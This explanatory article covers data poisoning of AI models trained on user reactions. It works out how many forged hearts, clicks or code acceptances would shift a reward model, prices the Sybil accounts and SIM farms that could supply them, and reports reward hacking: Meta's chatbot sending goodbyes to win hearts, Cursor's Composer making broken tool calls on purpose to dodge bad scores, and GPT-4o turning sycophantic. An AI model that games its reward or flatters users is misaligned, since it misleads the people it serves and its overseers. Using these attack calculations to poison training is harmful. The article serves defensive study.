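# Faked expressions, engagement and reactions as a way to poison AI models trained on user feedback

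## How models learn from user reactions

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn in two broad stages. The developer first trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, then adjusts it to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to a certain tone. This second stage, called post-training, requires some measure of which answers are good. For years that measure came mostly from paid annotators, who compared answers under written guidelines. But annotators cost money, and their taste may not match that of the product's users. Users react to the model's answers for free, and several companies now train on those reactions.

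Anyone can open an account, so if a company trains a model on user reactions, somebody who fakes enough of them might change how the model behaves for everyone else. This would be a form of data poisoning, which means placing false or deliberately chosen examples in training data to change what a model learns. Whether it works depends a good deal on how the company processes reactions before using them to update the model.

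### Feedback, reward models and tuning

Explicit feedback is a judgement a user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Implicit feedback is a preference that a company infers from behaviour, such as copying an answer, keeping an edit, looking or smiling. The distinction is not always clear, and some authors count emoji reactions as implicit even though people tap them deliberately. Behavioural signals are records of what a user does, such as clicks, reactions, edits and mouse movements. Biometric signals are measurements of the body, such as facial expression, gaze, voice and brain activity. Some researchers have also trained models on biometric signals.

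The feedback channel is the path from a person's reaction to the training data, including the sensor, software and logs. Spoofing means making that channel record a reaction that nobody had. One person can do this from one account, but doing it at scale usually takes Sybil accounts, which one party controls and presents as separate people.

Most answers never get a reaction, which makes it hard to train a chatbot directly on the raw signals. Companies commonly start by training a reward model, a second model that predicts how well people will receive an answer and can score answers that no user has rated. They then use the scores for preference tuning, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. The common method is reinforcement learning, in which the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the chatbot's weights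 to favour high-scoring answers. A false reaction therefore affects the chatbot indirectly, by slightly changing the reward model and, through it, the scores of all the answers it rates.

### Meta's Love reactions

Meta has described one such system in unusual detail. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used "Love reactions", the heart emojis that people can attach to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. They measured how strongly hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down each correlated with retention, meaning that a new user was still active between days 8 and 14. Hearts had the strongest correlation, but only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get one.

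That rarity is a problem for training, because a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time. Han and colleagues therefore built a set of one million examples, 10% of which had a heart. Each example holds up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt, the response, and a label of 1 or 0. They used this set to train a reward model, P[Love], which estimates the probability that a response will receive a heart in a given context.

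Raising the share of messages with hearts from 0.1% to 10% gives each heart about a hundred times more weight in training than its frequency in live traffic would. A forged heart gains the same advantage if it gets into the sample. If 1,000 forged hearts all got in, they would make up 1% of the 100,000 positive examples. But it takes about 100 million messages to produce 100,000 hearts, and Han and colleagues do not give the odds that any particular heart ends up in the set.

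Users rarely put a heart on a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so P[Love] tended to give valid refusals lower scores. The team tried filtering the training data with a light safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They then decided against major filtering, kept adversarial examples in the data, and relied on a separate safety reward to correct the bias later. That may be a reasonable way to deal with unsafe answers, but it would do less against a forged preference for a brand or an opinion, since safety rewards aren't generally designed to penalize either.

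The next stage combined three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and Love. For each prompt, the chatbot generated four candidate answers, the relevant reward model picked the best, and the training software updated the chatbot towards it, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every version. Love had a weight of 0 in the baseline, 0.1 in the "moderate" version and 0.3 in the "aggressive" one.

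Meta then ran an A/B test, a live trial that assigns users to versions at random, with at least a million prompts per version. The results in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* show what the extra weight bought and what it cost:

| Version | Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
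| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The last column shows reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what the score was meant to measure. People often leave a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to have one, so the chatbot learned to send affectionate goodbyes. Both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one exchange, the aggressive version answered a user's gibberish with a goodbye, turn after turn. P[Love] was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so the team considered it useful only for tone and style.

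No attacker was involved, and a twofold difference in honest data went with a fourfold rise in the phrase at the highest weight. When only one message in a thousand gets a heart, doubling the rate for messages with some chosen feature takes about one extra heart per thousand such messages. This estimates the size of the correlation, but experiments with deliberately false feedback are needed to test whether a forged correlation would have the same effect on a model.

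Hearts also affect which model looks best. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average P[Love] score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users, and the team recommends using the score to screen releases, together with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. At the base rate in the live trial, a million prompts yield about 1,000 hearts, and the 28% gain adds about 280. A few hundred fake hearts could distort a comparison like that, but only if they were spread unevenly between versions. Someone who tapped hearts blindly from randomly assigned accounts would raise all versions alike, while someone who rewarded one style of answer would favour whichever version wrote that way more often.

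Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. They can also learn from a reaction to a single answer, so someone faking reactions doesn't need to see two answers side by side. In a side experiment on a public dataset, Meta's team split the pairs and trained a model on single answers labeled 1 or 0, and its accuracy at ranking answers fell by only 3%.

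### Clicks and code edits as reward

Meta has done something similar with clicks. Its Text Generation tool offers advertisers on Facebook new wordings for an ad, and Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained the model behind it on the click-through rate, which is clicks divided by views. They started from past campaigns in which an advertiser had run several texts with the same picture, title and target audience. From these they made pairs, and in each pair the text with the higher click-through rate counted as preferred. The reward model gives each text a score r, and under the standard Bradley-Terry formula the probability that text A beats text B is

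P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Reinforcement learning then trained the language model to write texts with a high r, minus penalties for length and for drifting from the original model. The team tested the resulting model, AdLlama, for ten weeks in 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. It raised click-through rates by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%, compared with a model that only imitated good ads.

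Each ad text's rating comes from thousands of people, so one person's false clicks should have little effect on it. Pairing the texts removes some of that protection because the label records only which text did better, without the size of the difference. If two texts had 10,000 views each and click-through rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, they would differ by 20 clicks, and 21 false clicks on the weaker text would reverse the label.

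Jiang and colleagues trained AdLlama in a single round on historical data. They mention feeding the results of its own ads back into training as a possible next step. Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, had a loop of that kind running for its Tab feature, which suggests the programmer's next edit. As Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) and collect the data for the next training step. There is no separate reward model here; the user's decision is the reward. In a simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If users accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

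0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model learns to show suggestions with an acceptance chance above 25% and to hold back the rest.

The same calculation shows how many false acceptances are needed to change what the model learns. If real programmers accept a suggestion 20% of the time, its expected reward is −0.05, and the model should learn to drop it. If more than one in sixteen of the suggestion's appearances end in a false acceptance, its average acceptance rate passes 25% and the model should learn to keep it. The one-in-sixteen figure is only an illustration, because Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion, among other things.

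In March 2026 Cursor applied the approach to Composer, its model for larger programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the cycle. Software on the user's machine turns interactions into signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with the current version of the model, distils them into rewards, adjusts the model's weights, tests the new version for regressions, and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. In live trials with Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

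Composer itself learned to game its reward. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the model had made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The model learned to make a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task, since a discarded example could not earn a bad score. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch than simulated training does, because real users who want to get something done will not put up with them. This is plausible for honest users, but it assumes that the reactions come from people trying to get work done, and a forger would only pretend to be doing that. However, the researchers report that the live signal is noisy and that training needs large batches to make any progress, so a handful of false reactions within one five-hour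 cycle would probably have little effect.

It is unclear whether the five-hour loop still runs, but Cursor has continued to use user behaviour as training material. In May 2026 it announced a successor, Composer 2.5, trained with a form of reinforcement learning that uses textual feedback. In July it released Grok 4.5, which it had trained jointly with SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data on how users interact with code and software tools, while the reinforcement learning used constructed problems. Cursor did not mention live updates in the announcement. For Grok 4.6, in August, it used model-based checks to filter out problematic traces, which are records of a model's work on a task. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor that month (Cursor, 2026) and had renamed the product by December,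 as Smith (2026) reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*.

### The GPT-4o episode

User ratings can make a model behave badly even when nobody is attacking it. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

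OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. It said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The other changes included some to memory and to the freshness of the data. OpenAI did not measure how much of the shift came from the ratings, so the episode is good evidence that training on user ratings can increase sycophancy, but poor evidence of how much.

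Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests looked good, and so did the A/B test, which relied on thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because users had responded well. Users' preference for agreeable answers had influenced the training through their ratings, and it then made the A/B test results look favorable too. Forged ratings could likewise distort both stages if a company used them to train a model and to decide whether to release it.

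OpenAI kept training on ratings, but it promised to change how it collects and weighs feedback, giving heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B test looks good.

### Where a forged reaction enters the mathematics

Even honest feedback is hard to read, because silence is ambiguous. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't copy it may have liked it just as well. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, put this into a formula:

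Y = Y* × T

Y is the recorded signal, for instance that the user copied the response. Y* is 1 if the user is satisfied with the response and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if the user would act on being satisfied in that situation and 0 otherwise. A signal appears only when Y* and T are both 1. T varies a lot with the kind of conversation, since people often copy good factual answers but hardly ever copy good small talk.

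Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates how likely the user was to be satisfied with each response and how likely they were to act, then uses both estimates to infer what each silence probably meant. Wang and colleagues tested it on three datasets with known ratings, part of which they hid to imitate implicit feedback. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the reward model explained 79% of the variance in the true labels, compared with 55% for a model that treated every silence as dislike. On HelpSteer, the figures were 31% and 12%.

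A forged event, F, is missing from the formula. With F added, the signal is also 1 whenever F is 1:

Y = 1 − (1 − Y* × T) × (1 − F)

The table sets out the four cases that Wang and colleagues distinguish, followed by a forged reaction to an answer that satisfied nobody.

| What happened | Y* | T | F | Y | How ImplicitRM counts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied user copies the answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Satisfied, with probability 1 |
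| Satisfied user does nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Probability of satisfaction estimated |
| Dissatisfied user would have copied a good answer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Probability of satisfaction estimated |
| Dissatisfied user would not have copied anyway | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Probability of satisfaction estimated |
| Somebody forges a copy | 0 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 1 | Satisfied, with probability 1 |

The method uses Y itself as the probability that a user was satisfied and acted. It adjusts only for uncertainty in the zeros and accepts every 1 as genuine. Wang and colleagues say they assume that observed feedback indicates a positive preference, and they leave false positives such as misclicks to later work. Their proof that the method is unbiased requires the estimated probabilities to be correct, which they are not once feedback is forged.

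A given rate of forgery makes them more wrong when genuine reactions are rarer. Let q be the chance that a message draws a genuine reaction and f the chance that it draws a forged one, independently of the first. The share of recorded reactions that have a genuine one behind them is then q / (q + f − qf). For Meta's hearts, q = 0.001, so one forgery per thousand messages lowers that share to about half. At AdLlama's click-through rate of about 3.1%, the same rate of forgery leaves it at 97%.

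Forged praise for some answers can also lower the scores of others that got no reaction. ImplicitRM uses each recorded reaction to learn where people tend to act, so forged copies in some type of conversation raise its estimate of T there. A higher T makes silence stronger evidence of dissatisfaction. For a response with an even chance of having satisfied the user, silence implies dissatisfaction with probability 0.53 if T has a probability of 0.1, and 0.67 if T has a probability of 0.5.

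### The attacker's two steps

An attacker must first get a false reaction recorded (F = 1, with the resulting Y kept in the logs), and that reaction must then change the model. The first step can succeed without the second. A thousand fake hearts in Meta's logs may never enter the million training examples, or they may enter but change the reward model too little to matter against the rewards for helpfulness and safety. A release test may also stop the altered model before it reaches anyone.

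An ordinary user controls the prompt, the reaction and, with some effort, the number of accounts. The prompt influences what the model writes, and so what there is to react to, but the user does not control the text directly. To reward a particular claim, an attacker must first get the model to produce it, or wait until it does. The user also does not control the data filters or the training, including the sampling, the weights on the different rewards and the timing of updates, and normally cannot see whether a given reaction reached the training data.

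## Training on faces, gaze, mouse movement and brain signals

Software can log a tapped heart or a kept edit directly, but it has to infer approval from a smile. A camera films the face, software extracts features such as the position of the mouth, and a trained model predicts from those features whether the person approved. The developer then uses the prediction as a reward. Researchers have trained models this way on faces, gaze, mouse movement and brain activity, but the predictions are often wrong.

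### Faces

In the largest early experiment, visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam spent up to 15 minutes training a computer-controlled Mario, the video game character (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020, *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*). They pressed one key to approve (+1) and another to disapprove (−1) while a camera filmed their faces. The learning method, TAMER, predicts how much reward the person would give each action in each situation, and Mario takes the action with the highest predicted reward. People pressed the keys a lot at first and much less later, so the researchers wanted to know whether facial expressions could supply the missing feedback.

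The team excluded 63 of the 561 visitors, most of them because they had misunderstood the instructions, interrupted their relatives, or got stuck and alternated approval and disapproval at random. The researchers told about half of the remaining 498 that Mario would also learn from their expressions, although it learned only from their key presses. Some visitors also saw a leaderboard comparing them with their family or friends.

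A neural network then used the two seconds of video around each key press to predict which key the person had pressed. The team tested it on people whose faces it had not trained on, using about 207,000 key presses in all. Its accuracy was 66% for visitors with neither the leaderboard nor the instruction about faces, 70% with only the instruction, 73% with only the leaderboard, and 78% with both, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

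Li and colleagues tested whether such guesses could teach Mario by replaying the recorded sessions with each key press replaced by the network's guess. In three of the four groups, Mario did only a little better than with random feedback. In the group with 78% accuracy, his score reached about 10 points, compared with about 20 when he learned from the actual key presses, reduced to approval or disapproval. Even this result relied on the key presses to identify when a person was judging something. Software using only the face would have to detect those moments itself, and as the researchers point out, people smile for many reasons unrelated to the agent.

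Visitors who thought their facial expressions mattered exaggerated them, and the network recognized those expressions more accurately. A deliberate expression may therefore be a clearer signal than an honest one, which would help someone fake approval.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, collected feedback without using keys. They had 17 people watch a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay rose with the taxi's earnings, which gave them a reason to care how it did. The team told them only that it was recording their reactions for research.

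Software extracted head position and the activation of facial action units (standard components of an expression, such as a raised eyebrow) from video at 30 frames a second. It also measured how fast the head moved back and forth, to detect nods and shakes. A neural network then estimated the probability of each of the three rewards from a short window of these features, including some from after the event because people take a moment to react.

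One such estimate is weak evidence, so the system added them up over a whole episode. There are six ways to rank three kinds of object by value. The system started with all six equally likely and updated them by Bayes' rule:

P(ranking | events, reactions) ∝ P(events | reactions, ranking) × P(ranking)

On episodes held back from training, the resulting rankings were better than chance (p = 0.002). In a small live test with ten new people, the taxi updated its ranking as it drove. It earned more than a randomly acting taxi in nine sessions, and in seven it ended up favouring a ranking that leads to the best behaviour. The network also transferred to a different task, in which 14 of the observers watched a robot arm sort rubbish. The network's ranking of the arm's eight trajectories had a correlation of 0.70 with the true order.

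Humans found the same task hard. Six of the researchers watched the recordings with the meaning of each event hidden and tried to tell which events were good. Five beat chance on average, but only one by a statistically significant margin.

The network in EMPATHIC receives the face and nothing about the task. Developers can therefore reuse it elsewhere, but it can't detect when somebody smiles at a crash, and the smile would count as evidence that crashes are good. The researchers paid their observers to want the right outcome, whereas a real user might want a different one. Cui and colleagues warn that a person who knows a system adapts to faces could change expression on purpose to manipulate it, a risk they call "Adversarial Reactions". Their example is a robot in a busy hospital that other people depend on, but they did not test the attack.

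### Hume AI and "human expression"

Hume AI, a voice AI company, set out to do something like this commercially. The psychologist Alan Cowen founded it in 2021 to train models on people's emotional feedback, according to Tech Brew's *This startup wants to make LLMs more emotive*. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, calls Hume's technique "reinforcement learning from human expression" and says it refines outputs towards the preferred qualities of a human voice.

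That description closely follows Hume's announcement of a voice model in May 2025. Cowen wrote in *Introducing EVI 3* that reinforcement learning had taught the model to "identify and hone the preferred qualities of any human voice". He didn't explain whose preferences these were, or whether people had expressed them through their tone, their faces or an ordinary rating form. The "expression" in the name could refer to the model's expressive speech.

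Hume AI had been more explicit in early 2024, when it wrote in *Introducing a new evaluation for creative ability in Large Language Models* that it was optimizing language models by "learning from listeners' expressive reactions to language". It gave no method or results for this, and the evaluation it was announcing used plain ratings from 1 to 5 by people recruited online. An undated Hume AI product page, *Emotional intelligence for any application*, advertised a voice interface that "learns from users' reactions to self-improve". This is the company's clearest claim to have trained a commercial product on live reactions, but it is marketing copy, and the company didn't explain which reactions it recorded or what they changed.

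Hume AI has since moved away from its emotional-feedback plan. By January 2025, Tech Brew was describing that plan as the company's original goal and generative voice models as its current business. PYMNTS's *Google Recruits Hume CEO Alan Cowen to Bolster Voice AI Efforts* and eWEEK's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) both cite a Wired report that, a year later, Google DeepMind signed a licensing agreement with Hume and hired Cowen and several engineers. By November 2026, Hume AI called itself a "data and evaluation layer" for voice AI. Hume AI's *Introducing the first audio-native decision model* describes products that include tests by trained raters, and Hugging Face's *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ* describes human preference data for reinforcement learning. An outsider would probably find it harder to pose as a trained rater than as an anonymous user.

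### Mouse movement and gaze

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, June 2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and York University, is the most direct test so far of whether this kind of signal can improve a chatbot. The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker picked a topic from Wikipedia, asked one or two chatbots at least three questions about it, and rated the answers. Workers compared two answers side by side in 695 of the 1,336 tasks and saw one answer at a time in the other 641.

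Every tenth of a second, the website recorded the mouse position and an estimate of where the worker was looking. The gaze estimate came from an ordinary webcam after a short calibration, and the site stored coordinates rather than video. The team used these recordings to calculate features such as the time spent on each answer, the share of the text the worker had reached, and the difference in reading time between the two answers. The idea is that people spend longer on an answer they like and are more likely to finish it.

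A random forest, which combines the votes of many small decision trees, then predicted which answer the worker preferred. The team used its predictions for preference tuning on eight small language models, with a method that gives more weight to the predictions the forest was most confident about. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored answers to 300 questions from 1 to 10 before and after the tuning. Chang and colleagues compared several sources of reward for the side-by-side tasks:

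| Source of the reward | Preferences predicted correctly | Gain in answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers only | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze, without mouse | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse, without gaze | 63% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64% | 0.19 |
| The workers' own stated choices | – | 0.11 |

The paper's two main results come from different versions of the forest. The version using both mouse and gaze data predicted preferences best, raising accuracy from 55% to 64%, but the version using only mouse data produced better chatbots, raising the tuning gain from 0.12 to 0.35. The researchers suspect that the version with gaze overfitted to noise in the webcam data. They also chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the examples they later used to measure accuracy, so the 64% is probably somewhat too high.

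The gain of 0.35 is small on a ten-point scale but well outside the margin of error, about 0.05 for each figure. Oddly, the workers' stated choices did worse than predictions of those same choices. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the stated choices having no confidence scores, so each counted the same whether or not the worker cared. If they are right, part of the benefit may come from knowing which comparisons to ignore.

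A small check with human judges was consistent with these results. On 30 questions to one of the eight models, judges preferred the answers from the version tuned on mouse and gaze data 37% of the time and the untuned version's answers 15% of the time, and the rest were ties. With text-only tuning, they preferred the tuned version's answers 25% of the time and the untuned version's 32% of the time.

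Mouse movement is informative largely because people have to scroll. Long answers overflowed their boxes, so workers had to move the pointer over them to keep reading, and mouse and gaze followed each other closely. The gain from mouse data was also largest for these answers. With short answers, mouse and gaze were only weakly connected, and the forest relied more on gaze. Mouse movement would probably be less informative on a page that showed every answer in full.

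The forest can't score an answer until somebody has read it, whereas Meta's reward model for hearts needs only the text. Each round of training therefore requires new people to read new answers, which makes the method expensive and also gives an attacker a new chance to fake reactions.

The team had to clean its data even though nobody was attacking it. At first it accepted only workers with Amazon's "master" status, and later also those with at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% acceptance rate. The webcam calibration had to reach 70% accuracy. Even so, 39 of the 83 workers fell below a threshold for how much of their gaze landed on the answers or how much of the text they had viewed. After reading the summaries that workers wrote at the end of each task, the team removed 24 people whose summaries were weak or non-committal, along with 9.4% of the tasks, leaving 59 workers. Chang and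 colleagues attribute the 1,336 tasks to 83 workers in one place and to 59 in another, so it is unclear whether the total includes the discarded tasks.

These workers were experienced and knew that a camera was tracking their eyes, but the team still rejected more than a quarter of them. A company recording ordinary users would have no written summaries to rely on.

### Brain signals

An error-related potential is a brief change in the brain's electrical activity after a person notices a mistake, whether their own or a machine's. It appears within about half a second, and electrodes on the scalp can detect it using electroencephalography (EEG). The signal is attractive for training robots because the person doesn't have to press anything or decide to react. However, a single response is tiny compared with the rest of the brain's activity and with interference from blinks and muscles, so researchers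 train a decoder on many labelled examples to estimate the probability that the person has just seen an error.

The simplest way to use this probability is to subtract it from the ordinary reward:

reward = task reward − w × P(error)

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025) used error signals decoded from brain activity to train a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles. The arm did about as well as one trained on a detailed reward that engineers had written by hand. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, by Kim and colleagues the same year, varied w, the weight given to the brain signal. A suitable weight sped up learning compared with a reward for success alone, but the results varied widely, and the benefit disappeared when the weight was too high.

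A made-up example shows why that can happen. Suppose the decoder gives an average error probability of 0.7 after a bad move and 0.3 after a good one, and the arm needs 50 good moves to earn a task reward of 1. Even a perfect run then incurs a total penalty of 15w from false alarms. With a weight of w = 0.01, the penalty is 0.15, so the arm still gains by finishing the task. With w = 0.1, the penalty is 1.5, which exceeds the task reward, and the arm does best by not moving if standing still triggers no error signals. Developers therefore have a reason unrelated to security to keep w low, and a low w also limits what a forged brain signal could achieve.

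### Which signals reach deployed models

Companies already train models on behavioural signals. Meta has used hearts and ad clicks, and Cursor has used what programmers did with its suggestions. There is much less evidence that companies train on the signals in this section. The face studies took place in a museum and a laboratory, and the robot studies depended on EEG recordings, which few users of any product could supply. Hume claimed in its marketing that it trained on spontaneous emotional reactions, but never published enough detail to show what it did.

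Mouse movement is the most likely of these signals to be used next. Chang and colleagues describe it as readily available at scale in real products, whereas eye tracking is not yet widely accessible. Any website can record the pointer without a camera or a headset. This doesn't show that a company has trained a chatbot on the data, and companies don't always disclose what they train on. For now, an attacker trying to poison a deployed model would be much more likely to succeed with reactions, clicks and edits than with faked facial expressions. Biometric attacks are worth studying mainly because developers could still design the feedback channel to account for forgery.

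### Why noise helps a forger

Noise in a feedback signal makes each forged reaction count for more against the honest ones. Suppose 100 honest users all prefer answer A to answer B, and the reward model infers their preference correctly 64% of the time, as in the mouse-and-gaze experiment. It records 64 preferences for A and 36 for B, a lead of 28. A forger who can reliably produce the pattern that the model classifies as "prefers B" needs 28 false reactions to cancel that lead. At 95% accuracy, the lead would be 90, and the forger would need 90 false reactions. A developer may give a noisy signal little weight because it is often wrong, which limits the damage as long as the weight stays low.

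Forged reactions are also harder to detect when the signal is noisy. A company could check its users by comparing the preferences it infers from their behaviour with trusted judgements of the same answers. If the signal is 95% accurate, an honest user who shares those judgements will disagree with them 5% of the time, while a user whose signals are random will disagree half the time. The company needs about ten answers to tell the two apart with a 5% risk of error either way. If the signal is 64% accurate, the honest user will disagree 36% of the time, and the company needs about 130 answers. A careful forger would behave normally most of the time. If only one reaction in ten is false, and the false ones always contradict the trusted judgement, the company needs roughly 100 answers with the accurate signal and more than 600 with the noisy one.

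Differences between people also make fakes harder to filter out. In the mouse-and-gaze data, some workers read steadily to the end, others jumped back and forth, and some barely read the answer at all. A filter that accepts all of these will also let through a lot of invented behaviour, and a stricter one will throw out honest users. Chang and colleagues removed 24 workers and kept 59. If all 24 were among the 39 who fell below a threshold, then the thresholds also caught 15 of the workers who were kept, or about a quarter. At that rate, if the thresholds were applied to 10,000 users, 100 of them forgers, they would flag about 2,500 honest users. Even if they also caught every forger, 96% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest users.

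Comparing people with their own past behaviour would avoid some of these false alarms. Cui and colleagues expect that training on a specific person would make facial reactions easier to interpret. A personal baseline could also reveal a sudden change, such as when somebody takes over an account. It would do little against Sybil accounts, because the forger has supplied their behaviour from the first day.

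## How fake engagement is produced and what it costs

Faking thousands of reactions to a chatbot requires many Sybil accounts. Vendors already sell such accounts, along with likes, views and comments from them, to people who want to look popular on social media. Researchers have tracked the prices and tested what buyers receive. Comparable figures for chatbot feedback are hard to find, so social media is the best guide to what an attack would cost, although a like on a public post differs from a reaction to a chatbot in several ways.

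### Accounts and phone numbers

Producing fake engagement usually involves several businesses. Some control large stocks of phone numbers. Others use the numbers to register accounts, or resell existing accounts. Shops then sell packages such as 100 likes or 1,000 views, which the accounts deliver. The largest sellers do all of this themselves and also offer customer support.

Most platforms text a code to each new user, assuming that a working phone belongs to a person. SIM farms get around this check with banks of devices that hold thousands of SIM cards and receive the codes automatically. In October 2025, European police shut one down and seized 1,200 devices and 40,000 active SIM cards, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down SIM farm network that scammed thousands of victims*. CyberScoop reported that Europol had traced more than 49 million accounts to the network. That is over 1,200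 accounts per active card, though police also found hundreds of thousands of other cards. Sellers can get that many accounts from one card because it works for hundreds of platforms.

In *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Science, 2025), Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues measured the cost of these verifications. They built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which records sellers' daily prices for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. The global average was $0.10 for X and Instagram, $0.11 for TikTok, $0.89 for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

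These are list prices, and verification sometimes fails. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American accounts on Facebook, it succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. If both charged the US average of $0.26 and kept the money for failed attempts, a working account would cost about $1.24 from the first and at most $0.29 from the second. Much of the difference in success rates came from the type of phone number. Platforms recognize and block many virtual numbers, but a number on a physical SIM card from an ordinary carrier looks like any other customer's.

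### Bots, paid people, stolen accounts and language models

The cheapest accounts are simple bots, scripts that log in and repeat the same few actions. They are good enough to fake views and likes. A script can also send a chatbot a stock question and tap a heart under the answer, but thousands of accounts asking similar questions would form an obvious pattern.

Some sellers pay people to click instead of using scripts. Kallioniemi's opinion piece *How we're being manipulated on social media* describes an industry of digital labourers in countries such as India, the Philippines and Vietnam. A paid worker can pass a test that stops a script and can hold a sensible conversation with a chatbot. A worker who reads the answer before rating it also produces the scrolling and reading times of a real reader, so only the preference is false. The drawback for the attacker is that each reaction takes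 a person's time.

A hijacked account belongs to a real person who has lost control of it, for instance through a stolen password. It already has a history and often a real phone number, so checks at registration don't catch it. But someone has to steal each account, and its owner may notice.

Language models can now do much of the work that people used to be paid for. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 accounts on X that used generative AI to run automated conversations. Cyabra, a company that analyses fake accounts, classified 22% of 3,622 profiles that discussed the Russian drone incursion into Poland in September 2025 as fake. It found that newer fake accounts write comments that fit the post they reply to, often under posts by journalists or other people with large audiences, whereas older bots mostly interacted with each other. These findings depend on Cyabra's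 own detection methods, so the exact share is less reliable than the change in style. An account that can reply sensibly to a stranger's post could presumably also chat with an AI model and rate its answers.

### The NATO StratCom experiment

Cyabra's analysis appears in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), which reports a larger test of the market. In the test, which the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research organisation in Riga, has run since 2019, researchers buy fake engagement and track how much of it the platforms remove. Between September and November 2025, the team registered four accounts on each of seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts and ordered engagement for them from ten sellers.

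The sellers delivered 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares. These add up to 99,045, and the report's total of over 100,000 presumably includes the followers the team also bought. The team identified 30,011 accounts behind the engagement. Excluding views, each account averaged only about 2.4 actions, so a platform that looked for unusually busy accounts would have missed most of them.

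About 76.5% of the engagement arrived within 72 hours, down from 96% in 2024. The team treats slow delivery as a sign that a platform is resisting. It checked the posts for four weeks and the accounts after five:

| Platform | Market price of one account (euro cents) | Accounts gone after five weeks | Engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
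| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 83% or 68% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |

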